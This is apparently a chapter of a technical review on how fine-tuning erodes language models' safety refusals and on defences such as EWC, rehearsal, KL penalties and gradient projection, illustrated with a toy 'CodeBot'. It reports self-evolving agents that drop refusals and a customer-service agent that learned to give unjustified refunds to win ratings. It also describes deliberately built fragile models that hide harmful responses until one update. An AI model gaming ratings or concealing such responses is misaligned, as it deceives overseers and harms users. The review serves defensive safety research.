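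A model might stop refusing because it can no longer tell that a request is harmful. Tian and colleagues found evidence against this for harmful fine-tuning, but they used new classifiers for each version of a model. Cao and colleagues ran a stricter test for harmless fine-tuning by training simple classifiers on each original model's internal states and applying them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

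At the last token of the request, the frozen classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. The separation changed a few tokens later, at the final input token before the answer. In the runs that weakened refusal, it fell there to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the other runs, because harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side. At that token, a threshold set on the original model missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. The separation was smaller in models whose compliance had risen more.

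So the information that a request is harmful survives, but less of it reaches the point where the answer begins. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from different evidence in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. It rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The training also made the probability of refusing much more sensitive to small changes in the last layers' weights. By their measure, sensitivity in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. Opening the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the attack success rate without changing the weights, which would be hard to explain if the model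 had lost the information about what is harmful.

The effect of that phrase also fits the shallow-alignment explanation. In 2024 Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. A model that opens with "I can't" tends to go on refusing, and one that opens with "Sure" tends to comply. Fine-tuning therefore has to shift only a few probabilities to undo the training, and harmless instruction data can do this because their answers start by helping. Tian and colleagues' experiment suppressing refusal openings supports this explanation, but the refusals that turned harmful partway through show that the loss of safety isn't always confined to the opening.

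Elasticity is a different explanation, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024. A model has seen far more text in pretraining than in safety training, and they argue that further training of any kind lets it spring back toward its pretrained behaviour. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for signs of this. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, chosen at random, from those with the largest loss gradients, or from those with middling gradients. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which started with an attack success rate of 2.1%, the results were:

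| Examples used | Attack success rate | KL divergence, pretrained model | KL divergence, safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Middling gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Training on examples with large gradients left the model closer to its pretrained version and further from its safety-trained one, as elasticity predicts. The direct evidence of a pull toward the pretrained weights is weaker. Bach and colleagues compared the gradients with the direction from the safety-trained weights back to the pretrained ones. Large gradients pointed that way only slightly more than medium-sized ones, and only in the last layer. The fine-tuning loss is not computed on pretraining text, so any pull has to come from the way pretraining shaped the weights. If every kind of further training triggered this pull, training on mathematics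 and medical questions should also have weakened refusals in most of Cao and colleagues' models, but it did not. Elasticity may describe where models tend to drift, but the interference formula accounts for the same drift without assuming a pull.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, on examples that conflicted little, and on random ones. All three did comparable damage, and they conclude that gradient conflict is not the main cause. The formula still holds for any sufficiently small step, so if refusals were lost over many such steps, some of those steps must have interfered with them. But the experiment does count against choosing safe data by measuring conflict only once, before training starts, because the inner products can change later.

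Bach and colleagues had more success selecting examples by the size of the gradient than Guo and colleagues had selecting by its direction. This may be because, by a property of inner products, the change on d is at most the step size times the length of the loss gradient on h times the length of g(d), whichever way the gradients point. A small loss gradient therefore limits the damage even when the sensitive directions are unknown. It also limits learning, and choosing the examples with the smallest gradients lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with choosing those with mid-sized gradients.

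### Agents that train themselves

In all the experiments above, people chose the training data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that improve themselves from their own experience. An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions. Some of the agents changed their weights, and others only added to a written memory. Both kinds became less safe, but for different reasons.

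Absolute-Zero is a system that changes its weights. A single model invents programming problems, solves them, and receives rewards according to whether the code runs correctly. The problems contain no explicitly harmful material. Shao and colleagues compared models with 7 and 14 billion weights before and after this training, and all of them gave a smaller share of safe responses afterwards. They also ran the training themselves for 200 steps, testing the model every ten steps on 400 harmful requests, and the share of safe responses fell gradually. Further safety training raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still lower than before the Absolute-Zero training.

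Some of those starting models were base versions without a chat model's full safety training, so they had fewer trained refusals to lose. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, is a clearer example. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before it trained itself, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites.

An agent's memory can cause similar failures even when its weights don't change. SE-Agent, a coding agent, saves strategies from past problems and adds them to the model's later inputs. After three rounds on ordinary software problems, a version built on the 480-billion-weight Qwen3-Coder refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. Its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the remaining responses counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks. Telling the model to treat the saved strategies only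 as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory contained examples of a bad shortcut earning good feedback. One medical agent, whose records showed that patients liked reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The seven models tested behaved unsafely in an average of 71.8% of cases, but in none when they had no memory. In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then gave an unjustified refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had adopted refunds as a way to get good ratings.

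In the notation of the safety invariant, training changes the weights w, and memory changes the input x. If the dangerous set contains only the bare request for malware, the invariant doesn't cover the same request with a page of notes attached, because that is a different input. CodeBot could keep the same response to every input in the dangerous set after every weight update and still start writing malware because of its notes.

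### Why testing responses cannot predict the next update

Bakman and colleagues prove that testing a model's inputs and outputs, however thoroughly, cannot establish whether it will keep its refusals after further training, because two models can give identical responses to every possible input and still change differently after the same gradient step on harmless data.

Suppose we change the two-weight example so that CodeBot multiplies x₁ by two weights in succession, p and then q, whose product replaces w₁. It also multiplies x₂ by two weights of 1 each. Version A has p = 2 and q = 1, while version B has p = 4 and q = 0.5. Since p × q = 2 in both versions, they give the same score to every input, and the malware request d scores 2 in each.

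Now both versions learn from the antivirus question h, which scores 3 and should score −1, with a step size of 0.05. The slope s is again 4, so η × s is 0.2. The gradient for p is q, and the gradient for q is p:

| Version | New p | New q | Score on d after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 | 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 | 1.08, refuses |
| B | 4 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 3.9 | 0.5 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.3 | −1.17, complies |

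The inner product g(d) · g(h) equals p² + q², which is 5 in version A and 16.25 in version B. Both versions give the same responses before the step, so no test of those responses could reveal this difference.

Bakman and colleagues' proof does the same thing with matrices. Two successive linear layers compute W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with A⁻¹W₁ and W₂ with W₂A, where A is any invertible matrix, leaves the product unchanged because A and A⁻¹ cancel, but it changes the gradients. They write the output on d after one gradient step as a function of A and show that varying A can give that output any value, including a forbidden one. The proof needs some mild conditions, such as the model making some error on the update data, since otherwise there would be no step. Any test based on responses alone must give the same result for the original and altered models, even though one can stay safe after the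 step while the other gives a forbidden output.

Bakman and colleagues show in a second theorem that a hidden layer with n units can conceal up to n − 1 forbidden responses that all appear after the same update, so a layer of 4,096 units could conceal up to 4,095.

To test whether such models can exist at a realistic scale, they deliberately built fragile versions of two language models. They then trained both the fragile and the original versions for a single gradient step on 32 harmless examples. The table shows the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, for each source of examples.

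| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original, so a company choosing between them on test scores would have picked the fragile one. After the Alpaca step, the fragile models also revealed private information they had previously withheld, and the Llama version's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6% because it had started giving false answers. Further training on the same harmless examples didn't repair the damage. After 200 steps, the fragile Llama still gave safe responses to only 18.5% of the harmful instructions.

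The theorem proves that such models exist, and the experiments show that someone can build them, but neither is evidence that ordinary training produces them. The original Llama barely changed after one step, and the original Mistral lost only a few points. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether extreme fragility ever arises naturally, though they suspect that milder forms, which take several updates to appear, may do so. The scores before the update show that their fragile language models already responded slightly differently from the originals, so a broad enough test might have caught them. The guarantee that no test could do so applies only to the mathematical construction.

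The theorem rules out a forecast based on responses alone, but a developer can still test a model after an update. A developer with access to the weights can also calculate the gradients, or take the planned step on a copy and test the copy before releasing the update to users.

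## Penalties and rehearsal that hold old responses in place

A developer who cannot predict what an update will do to refusals can still train in a way that resists the damage. The common approach adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × drift

Drift is a number that grows as the model moves away from its released version, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily drift counts against learning the new data. Elastic weight consolidation measures drift in the weights. Learning without forgetting, KL anchoring and dark experience replay measure it in the responses, but on different inputs. All four methods penalize change but still allow it.

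### Springs on the important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), whose drift term is

½ × sum over all weights of F × (current weight − released weight)²

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its released value, and F, the Fisher information, is the spring's stiffness. To compute F for a weight, the developer takes the slope of the log-probability of the model's outputs on the old data with respect to that weight, squares it, and averages over the data. A weight therefore gets a stiff spring if a small change in it would alter the old outputs a lot.

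The stiffness has to vary between weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in one fixed way, then in another. With plain training, the network forgot the first task. When every weight had an equally stiff spring, the network remembered more of the first task but had too little freedom to learn the second. When the Fisher values set each spring's stiffness, it learned both.

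EWC also works in the two-weight CodeBot, which starts with weights (2, 1). The score on the malware request (1, 0) depends only on w₁, so EWC penalizes changes to w₁ but not to w₂. A user's correction sets the target score for the antivirus question (1, 1) to −1. The total loss is then lowest at (2, −3), a solution that plain gradient descent did not reach. It gives the antivirus question its target score and keeps the malware request's score at 2.

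Refusal weakens temporarily on the way there, because a spring exerts no force until its weight has moved. With a step size of 0.5, the first step takes the weights to (0, −1), just as it would without protection, and CodeBot complies with the malware request. With λ = 1, the second step brings w₁ back to 1 and CodeBot refuses again. Smaller steps make the dip shallower, but every method in this section that adds drift to the loss also exerts no force at first, because drift is at its minimum in the released model. This matters for a system that releases new versions after only a few steps.

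EWC can also resist changes that would do no harm. Suppose the developer wants to protect only the openly hostile request (1, −1), which scores 1. Its score depends equally on both weights, so both get springs. The plain correction lowers both weights by 2, which leaves this score at 1 even without protection. With λ = 2, however, the springs let each weight fall by only 1, so the antivirus question then scores 1 and CodeBot still refuses it. The full Fisher matrix would show that only the difference between the weights matters. EWC keeps only the diagonal because the full matrix for a billion weights has a billion billion entries.

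*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) suggests another reason for EWC's weak results in its image-recognition tests. The developer calculates F at one set of weights, and F may become unreliable as training moves the model away from those weights. The previous section described the same problem with sensitive directions, which also move during training.

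### Comparing responses

A penalty on the response to (1, −1) would not have resisted the correction, because that response did not change. Response penalties let the weights change as long as the outputs stay the same, which is closer to what the safety invariant requires. But they only measure drift on the inputs the developer chooses.

Learning without forgetting (LwF) uses the new training data to hold old responses in place. In the original version (Li and Hoiem, 2016, *Learning without Forgetting*), the developer runs the old image classifier on every new image and records the probability it gives each old label. The network is then trained to predict the new labels while still matching the recorded probabilities for the old ones. To give unlikely labels more weight in this matching, LwF takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results, which turns 99% and 1% into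 about 91% and 9%.

LwF needs no old data, which helps if the developer has lost it or isn't allowed to keep it. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that the new images may represent the old task poorly. This is a serious gap for refusals. Examples of how to use the March library contain no requests for ransomware, so the penalty doesn't directly measure CodeBot's response to one.

LwF can still help in the two-weight example. The antivirus question is the only new input, so the penalty pulls its score toward the old value of 3 while the correction pulls it toward −1. With equal weight on both, the score settles at 1. The malware request's score falls to 1 instead of 0, so CodeBot keeps refusing it, but only because it has learned half the correction and still refuses the antivirus question too. Li and Hoiem avoided such a direct conflict by giving old and new tasks separate output layers, but a language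 model normally uses the same output layer for everything.

KL anchoring can use stored dangerous prompts instead. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines the drift as

average over the stored prompts of KL(released model ‖ current model)

The paper trains on the released model's probabilities rather than on written refusals alone. Training on written refusals only raises the probability of the particular words in them, while the released model's probabilities also show how likely every alternative was at each point. The formula is less sensitive to lost refusals than the one used earlier for the invariant because it reverses the order and puts the released model first.

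Dark experience replay (DER), which Buzzega and colleagues proposed, is a form of rehearsal. It stores old inputs together with the old model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and its drift term is

average over the stored inputs of (stored logits − current logits)²

Buzzega and colleagues start from the KL penalty and switch to logits because converting them to probabilities loses information. Suppose the chance of complying with a request rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The KL divergence, in the order above, is less than 0.0001. The logit for compliance has risen by about 4.6 relative to refusal, and if only that logit changed, the squared difference is about 21. So DER can heavily penalize an increase in a rare harmful response that KL anchoring would barely penalize.

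To maintain a safety invariant, the developer would store dangerous prompts with the released model's logits and use those same logits as the reference for every later update. This keeps small increases in compliance from becoming the new baseline. Like a requirement of identical outputs, it also preserves the released model's mistakes, unless the developer first removes the prompts that model answered wrongly.

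### A comparison on refusals

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared these methods for the case where a company fine-tunes its model on data that a customer uploads. They first trained the base version of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. Then they fine-tuned it on 5,000 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative (SST2), or 10,000 Python programming tasks.

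DER could store 250 or 500 safety examples, equal to 5% of the task data. For LwF, Alssum and colleagues matched the model's last hidden states, instead of its output probabilities, on the customer's data. The attack success rates below are averages over three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, DirectHarm and HEx-PHI), with the model Llama Guard 3 as judge. The percentage score on the new task is in brackets.

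| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% (24.8) | 6.2% (95.4) | 46.4% (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8% (23.8) | 1.6% (92.2) | 8.7% (8.5) |
| LwF | 2.7% (20.4) | 2.1% (94.5) | 4.3% (18.9) |
| DER | 0.5% (22.0) | 0.7% (94.4) | 0.5% (18.9) |

EWC's penalty was too weak to keep the model safe on mathematics, where it still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and so strong on programming that the model lost more than half of its score. DER had the lowest attack success rate of the four rows on every task and lost at most 2.8 points of task performance. Refresh Learning, which replays safety examples and adds a brief unlearning step, had a slightly lower attack success rate, at 0.2% or less, but its accuracy on film reviews fell to 87.3%. Merging the weights of the safe and fine-tuned models left the attack success rate on mathematics at 16.0%.

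The damage from training on mathematics is surprising, because Cao and colleagues found that training on the same kind of problems left refusals mostly unchanged. They used finished chat models, whereas Alssum and colleagues added refusals to a base model themselves, which may have made those refusals easier to remove.

They then replaced part of the customer's data with harmful requests and compliant answers. On mathematics, the attack success rates were:

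| Harmful share of the data | No protection | LwF | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 4.8% |

LwF's protection held with 10% harmful data but collapsed with 20%. Alssum and colleagues attribute the collapse to the harmful examples differing so much from the safe model's training data that the model's internal states are hard to imitate. There is some reason to doubt the 10% result. In the main results, LwF's attack success rate on each of the three tasks is the same to one decimal place with clean data and with 10% harmful data, which would be an unlikely coincidence and may be a copying error.

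Most of DER's benefit seems to come from rehearsal, not from the logits. With 10% harmful data, the unprotected model had attack success rates between 76.7% and 86.9% on the three tasks. SafeInstr, an older method that only mixes written refusals into the training data, reduced these to 5.8%, 6.4% and 7.2%, and DER reduced them to 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7%. With only 50 stored examples on the mathematics task, DER's attack success rate was 3.5%, so protection extends from a small set to other requests of a similar kind.

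After the mathematics run with 10% harmful data, the DER model also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for the unprotected model. After the programming run, it refused 16.1%. The unprotected model is a poor baseline because it hardly refused anything, but over-refusal on this scale would annoy CodeBot's users. Alssum and colleagues describe the stored examples as unsafe prompts with refusals. Adding harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with helpful answers, might reduce the problem, though the developer would have to decide which requests count as dangerous.

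DER also did well on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, with attack success rates of 7.1% and 4.0% on mathematics, against 83.7% and 78.8% without protection. The models are old and small by the standards of late 2026. More importantly for CodeBot, each model went through only one round of adaptation after safety training, so the experiments don't show whether the same 250 examples would still protect a model after a hundred.

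### KL penalties on the new data

Developers can also compute a KL penalty on the new training data, as in LwF, without storing dangerous prompts. The results for refusals are mostly disappointing. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on four tasks, one after another, and averaged the attack success rate over the stages. A KL penalty that used no safety data changed this average from 36.7% to 33.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 43.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 16.6% to 17.8% for Qwen3-4B.

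When the new data contain harmful answers, the released model can be a poor reference for the penalty. It predicts each token from the part of the answer that comes before it, and after several words of a harmful answer it may well continue it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tried to correct this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to sort news articles by topic, with 10% harmful data. Attack success on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, was 95.0% without protection and 73.0% with an ordinary KL penalty.

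They then restricted the penalty to the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, including "I", "cannot" and "provide". This lowered the rate only to 69.0%, and giving more weight to the most affected tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest improvement came from mixing into the reference predictions that the released model made without seeing the user's prompt, which lowered the rate to 10.5%. Topic accuracy stayed at about 89% throughout.

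Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, had more success with a KL penalty against a different problem, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour and hindered it on an arithmetic task that required responses unlike the original model's. As in the two-weight version of LwF, the penalty protected the model partly by limiting how much it learned.

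Kaczér and colleagues found that rehearsal worked best overall among the methods they compared, provided they chose the examples well. They scored each candidate example by how much worse deliberately misaligned models predicted its answer than the aligned model did, then mixed the highest-scoring examples into the training data. Many of these were refusals, which made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. They filtered the refusals out, but a developer who wants to protect refusals couldn't do that.

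### Why a strong signal can outweigh a fixed penalty

A small calculation shows the limit of a fixed penalty. Suppose the released CodeBot complies with a certain malware request 1% of the time, and its new training data reward compliance with that request. Let p be the new probability of complying, and let a be the weight of this example in the training loss, so that it contributes −a × ln(p). The developer adds λ times the KL divergence from the released model, with the released model first. Setting the slope of the total to zero gives

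p = (a + 0.01 × λ) / (a + λ)

The resulting compliance is a weighted average of the 100% that the new data train toward and the original 1%. With the penalty weight λ at 10, compliance is 2% when the signal strength a is 0.1, 10% when a is 1, and 91% when a is 100. For any λ, a strong enough signal can push compliance arbitrarily close to 100%. The penalty's slope is zero at the released model's behaviour, so even a weak signal moves the response a little before the penalty balances it.

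The developer could increase λ, but keeping compliance at or below 1.1% in this example requires a λ at least 989 times as large as a. A penalty that strong may stop the model from learning much else, and the developer has to choose it before knowing which behavior the data will reinforce. Wang and colleagues found that their penalty began to interfere with the new task when the penalty's weight exceeded 5. Even at a weight that worked well, the raw scores of the protected tokens declined gradually during training.

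When the new data don't directly reward harmful responses, there may be weights that satisfy both terms, as there were at (2, −3), and a penalty can then succeed without a compromise between them. This fits DER's results on mathematics, where the attack success rate was 0.5% with clean data and rose steadily as the share of harmful examples grew. The simple formula predicts a gradual change, so it doesn't explain LwF's sudden collapse. CodeBot users who accept working exploit code would reward harmful responses in every update.

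### Choosing gentler training examples

A developer can weaken the training signal instead of strengthening the penalty. Bach and colleagues do this without stored safety data by selecting examples with middling gradients. For each batch, their algorithm discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average, computes the gradient of each remaining example, and keeps those with gradient lengths closest to the median, up to 20% of the batch.

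On the sequence of four tasks (general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension), the average attack success rates were:

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 17.4% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 14.1% | 6.0% |

Average task performance was about the same as with plain fine-tuning on the first two models and 3.9 points higher on the third. Training took 1.5 times as long. Limiting the length of large gradients, which takes much less computation, only reduced the rate on Qwen2.5-7B to 31.2%, so it matters which examples the model learns from and not just how large each step is.

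The rate varied widely between stages, which the averages don't show. For Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation was 17.3 points, almost as large as the average. An invariant has to hold after every update, so a developer would need to know the rate at the worst stage.

Few of the discarded examples were about anything sensitive. In an audit of 10,000 instructions, those with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group, and many were classification or short factual questions. The gradients were large because the model had been trained to give long answers and these examples required very short ones. Filtering them out may be harmless for general instructions, but a large gradient can also mean that the model was confidently wrong. The correction to CodeBot's antivirus refusal was an example of this, so a filter might discard what the user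 wanted CodeBot to learn.

### Retention as a constraint

A constraint states which changes are unacceptable and lets training do anything else. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety*, minimise the loss on a new task subject to

loss on protected task k after the update − loss on it before ≤ 0, for every k

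Unlike matching old responses, this allows protected behaviour to improve. The requirement also applies to each task separately, not to the average.

The constrained problem can be solved approximately by adding a penalty of β/2 times the squared violation for each protected task, averaged over the tasks. Each task's contribution to the gradient is then proportional to β times its violation, so it is zero while the constraint holds and grows as performance gets worse. A fixed penalty weight would keep acting on every task, including those that already meet their constraints. Because the method is still a penalty, training can settle at a small violation if the new task persistently conflicts with a protected one. A developer who wants the limit to hold has to keep raising β or reject the update.

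Li and colleagues tested the approach on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one experiment, they tried to improve its recognition of dressing rooms while protecting its accuracy on 364 other kinds of scene. With a fixed weight of 10,000 on the protected scenes, accuracy still fell on about 30 of them, and recognition of dressing rooms did not improve. The adaptive version preserved accuracy on the protected scenes and improved recognition of dressing rooms.

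On driving images, they counted how many of five runs lost no accuracy on any protected class. To improve recognition of fog, they varied the number of examples used to check each protected class:

| Examples per protected class | Runs with no loss | Accuracy on fog |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | – | 39.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 57.2% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 49.3% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 42.8% |

Retaining every old response limited the improvement to about 3 points, compared with almost 18 when the check was too weak to work. In another case, retention limited improvement much less, and accuracy on tunnels rose from 10.6% to 87.2% with no loss in any run. When one model was updated first for overcast skies and then for fog, its recognition of snow slipped slightly during the second update.

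The constraint covers stored examples, and Li and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the model can do on new examples from the same source. For a loss between 0 and 1, n examples per task, m protected tasks and 95% confidence, one term of the bound is

2 × √(ln(2m / 0.05) / (2n))

With five protected tasks and 4,000 examples each, this term alone is about 0.05, or 5 percentage points if the loss counts errors. Reducing it to 0.1 percentage points would take more than ten million examples per task. The bound also assumes that future inputs resemble the stored ones, but people trying to get malware out of CodeBot will look for requests unlike those.

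## Removing the part of an update that would change protected responses

Gradient projection changes an update before it is applied, whereas a penalty has no effect until a protected response has started to move. The developer works out which part of a proposed step would alter the protected responses, subtracts that part and applies the rest. According to the interference formula, an output should barely move if the inner product of the step and that output's gradient is zero, however much the new data would otherwise change it.

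### Orthogonal projection

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, worked out the standard version for image classifiers that learn one task after another. To use it on refusals, the developer runs the model on each listed dangerous example and computes the gradient of a protected output, such as the refusal score. These gradients usually overlap, so the next job is to turn them into a basis, a set of mutually perpendicular directions that spans the same space. The Gram–Schmidt procedure takes the gradients one at a time and subtracts from each whatever lies along the directions already in the basis. Then, at every training step, the developer computes the loss gradient g on the new data and removes its component along each basis direction v:

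projected g = g − sum over all v of [(g · v) / (v · v)] × v

Each training step moves the weights against the projected gradient instead of the original one. Farajtabar and colleagues prove that a small enough step still lowers the loss on the new data, unless the projection has removed the whole gradient.

In the two-weight CodeBot, the weights start at (2, 1), and the user's correction to the antivirus question (1, 1) gives a loss gradient of (4, 4). The protected output is the score on the malware request (1, 0), and its gradient is also (1, 0). Removing the component of (4, 4) along that direction, which is (4, 0), leaves (0, 4). A step of size 1 then takes the weights to (2, −3).

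| Input | Score before | After the plain step | After the projected step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus question (1, 1) | 3, refuses | −1, answers | −1, answers |
| Malware request (1, 0) | 2, refuses | 0, complies | 2, refuses |
| Disguised malware request (1, 0.8) | 2.8, refuses | −0.8, complies | −0.4, complies |

EWC eventually reached the same weights, but CodeBot complied with the malware request along the way. Projection reaches those weights in one step, without CodeBot complying.

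The last row is a malware request that the developer did not list, and it comes with a fairly convincing story about defensive research. CodeBot refused it at release and complies after the projected step, so projection did hardly better here than no protection. The request's gradient, (1, 0.8), has a large component along the second weight, which the projection left free to change. Projection fully protects an unlisted request only if its gradient is a combination of the listed requests' gradients.

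*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same operation to real corrections of this type. It takes gradients from harmful requests, finds the few directions that account for most of them, and removes those directions from the gradients from harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

### Projecting only when the gradients conflict

Full projection also blocks welcome changes, such as an update that would make CodeBot refuse malware more firmly. A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory), which Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018), allows them. At each step it draws a random batch of stored old examples and computes r, the gradient of their average loss. If g · r is zero or more, the step on the new data doesn't raise the old loss, to first order, and A-GEM leaves it alone. If g · r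 is negative, A-GEM uses

g − [(g · r) / (r · r)] × r

Suppose the loss on the malware request falls as its refusal score rises, so that r = (−1, 0). The antivirus correction gives g · r = −4, and A-GEM turns (4, 4) into (0, 4), just as full projection does. If another lesson had the gradient (−4, −4), which pushes both weights up, g · r would be 4, so A-GEM would let the malware request's refusal score rise, while full projection would hold it at 2.

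A-GEM constrains only the average loss over old tasks, which saves computation but can let the loss on one task rise. Its predecessor, GEM, kept a separate constraint for every old task and had to solve an optimisation problem whenever a step broke one. Chaudhry and colleagues say that GEM gives the better guarantee for the worst-affected task and A-GEM the better one for average accuracy. For example, if an update would raise the loss on malware requests by 1 and lower the loss on an equal number of fraud requests by 2, the average would fall, so A-GEM would leave the update unchanged even though it weakens the malware refusals.

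A-GEM also relies on loss gradients, which, as Farajtabar and colleagues point out, can be close to zero on examples the model already handles well. If the stored loss is the squared distance from the released score of 2, its gradient r is exactly zero at release, so A-GEM does not constrain the first step, even though the gradient of the score itself is still (1, 0).

Alssum and colleagues included A-GEM in the comparison described in the previous section. It stored examples from safety training and used them only to compute r. The attack success rates for Llama-2-7B were:

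| Training data | Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Harmless | A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmless | DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 10% harmful | No protection | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| 10% harmful | A-GEM | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| 10% harmful | DER | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |

With harmless data, A-GEM protected refusals about as well as DER, and it lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on mathematics and not at all on the other two tasks. With harmful examples in the mix, several times as many attacks succeeded as with DER. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to conflicting objectives, since the harmful examples train the model to do what the stored refusals train it not to do. Another likely reason is that A-GEM blocks steps that would raise the average loss but does nothing to restore refusals that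 weaken anyway, whereas DER's penalty grows as they weaken.

### Why projected responses still drift

Projection keeps protected responses fixed only to first order, because a gradient gives the slope at the current weights and the slope changes as the weights move. Suppose a refusal score is the product of two weights, a × b, both equal to 1. The gradient is (b, a), or (1, 1), so a move of (0.1, −0.1) is perpendicular to it and should leave the score at 1, but the score falls to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The gradient is now (0.9, 1.1), which is no longer perpendicular to that move. Five such moves in total, made without recomputing the gradient, lower the score to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

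Recomputing the gradient before each move helps. Five moves of the original length, each perpendicular to the current gradient, leave the score at about 0.95. Making the moves shorter without recomputing it doesn't help, because fifty moves a tenth as long end at the same weights.

Farajtabar and colleagues call stale gradients an "inherent limitation" because their learner no longer has the old data and cannot recompute them. They trained a small network on five versions of a digit-recognition task, each with its pixels shuffled differently, and stored 200 gradients per version. Final accuracy on the first version was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for plain training and 93.2% for a network trained on all the data together. A-GEM, which stored examples and could compute fresh gradients from them, reached 85.5%.

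A developer who wants to protect refusals can keep the dangerous prompts and recompute the directions during training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, recompute directions at regular intervals, but to protect a model's general abilities during safety training. They remove the part of each safety update that would damage those abilities. On Qwen2.5-7B, this projection increased the average performance gain of two-stage safety training from 34.0% to 42.7%. They describe the result as first-order, not as a global guarantee.

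Springer and colleagues list projection among the defences that address only the "initial snapshot" of a problem that changes during training. Their theorem, however, covers ordinary training that starts perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then curves into them. If a developer removes the same directions from every step, the weights can't move along them at all, but other directions can become sensitive, as in the a × b example. The criticism is therefore strongest against methods that check for conflict only once or never refresh their directions.

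*PLATE* (Cosentino, 2026) describes an exact version of the guarantee, based on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network receives from the one before. If multiplying the change in a layer's weights by every list of activations from the protected inputs gives zero, the layer's output for those inputs stays the same. If this is true of every layer, the network's final output for those inputs is also identical, however large the change in weights.

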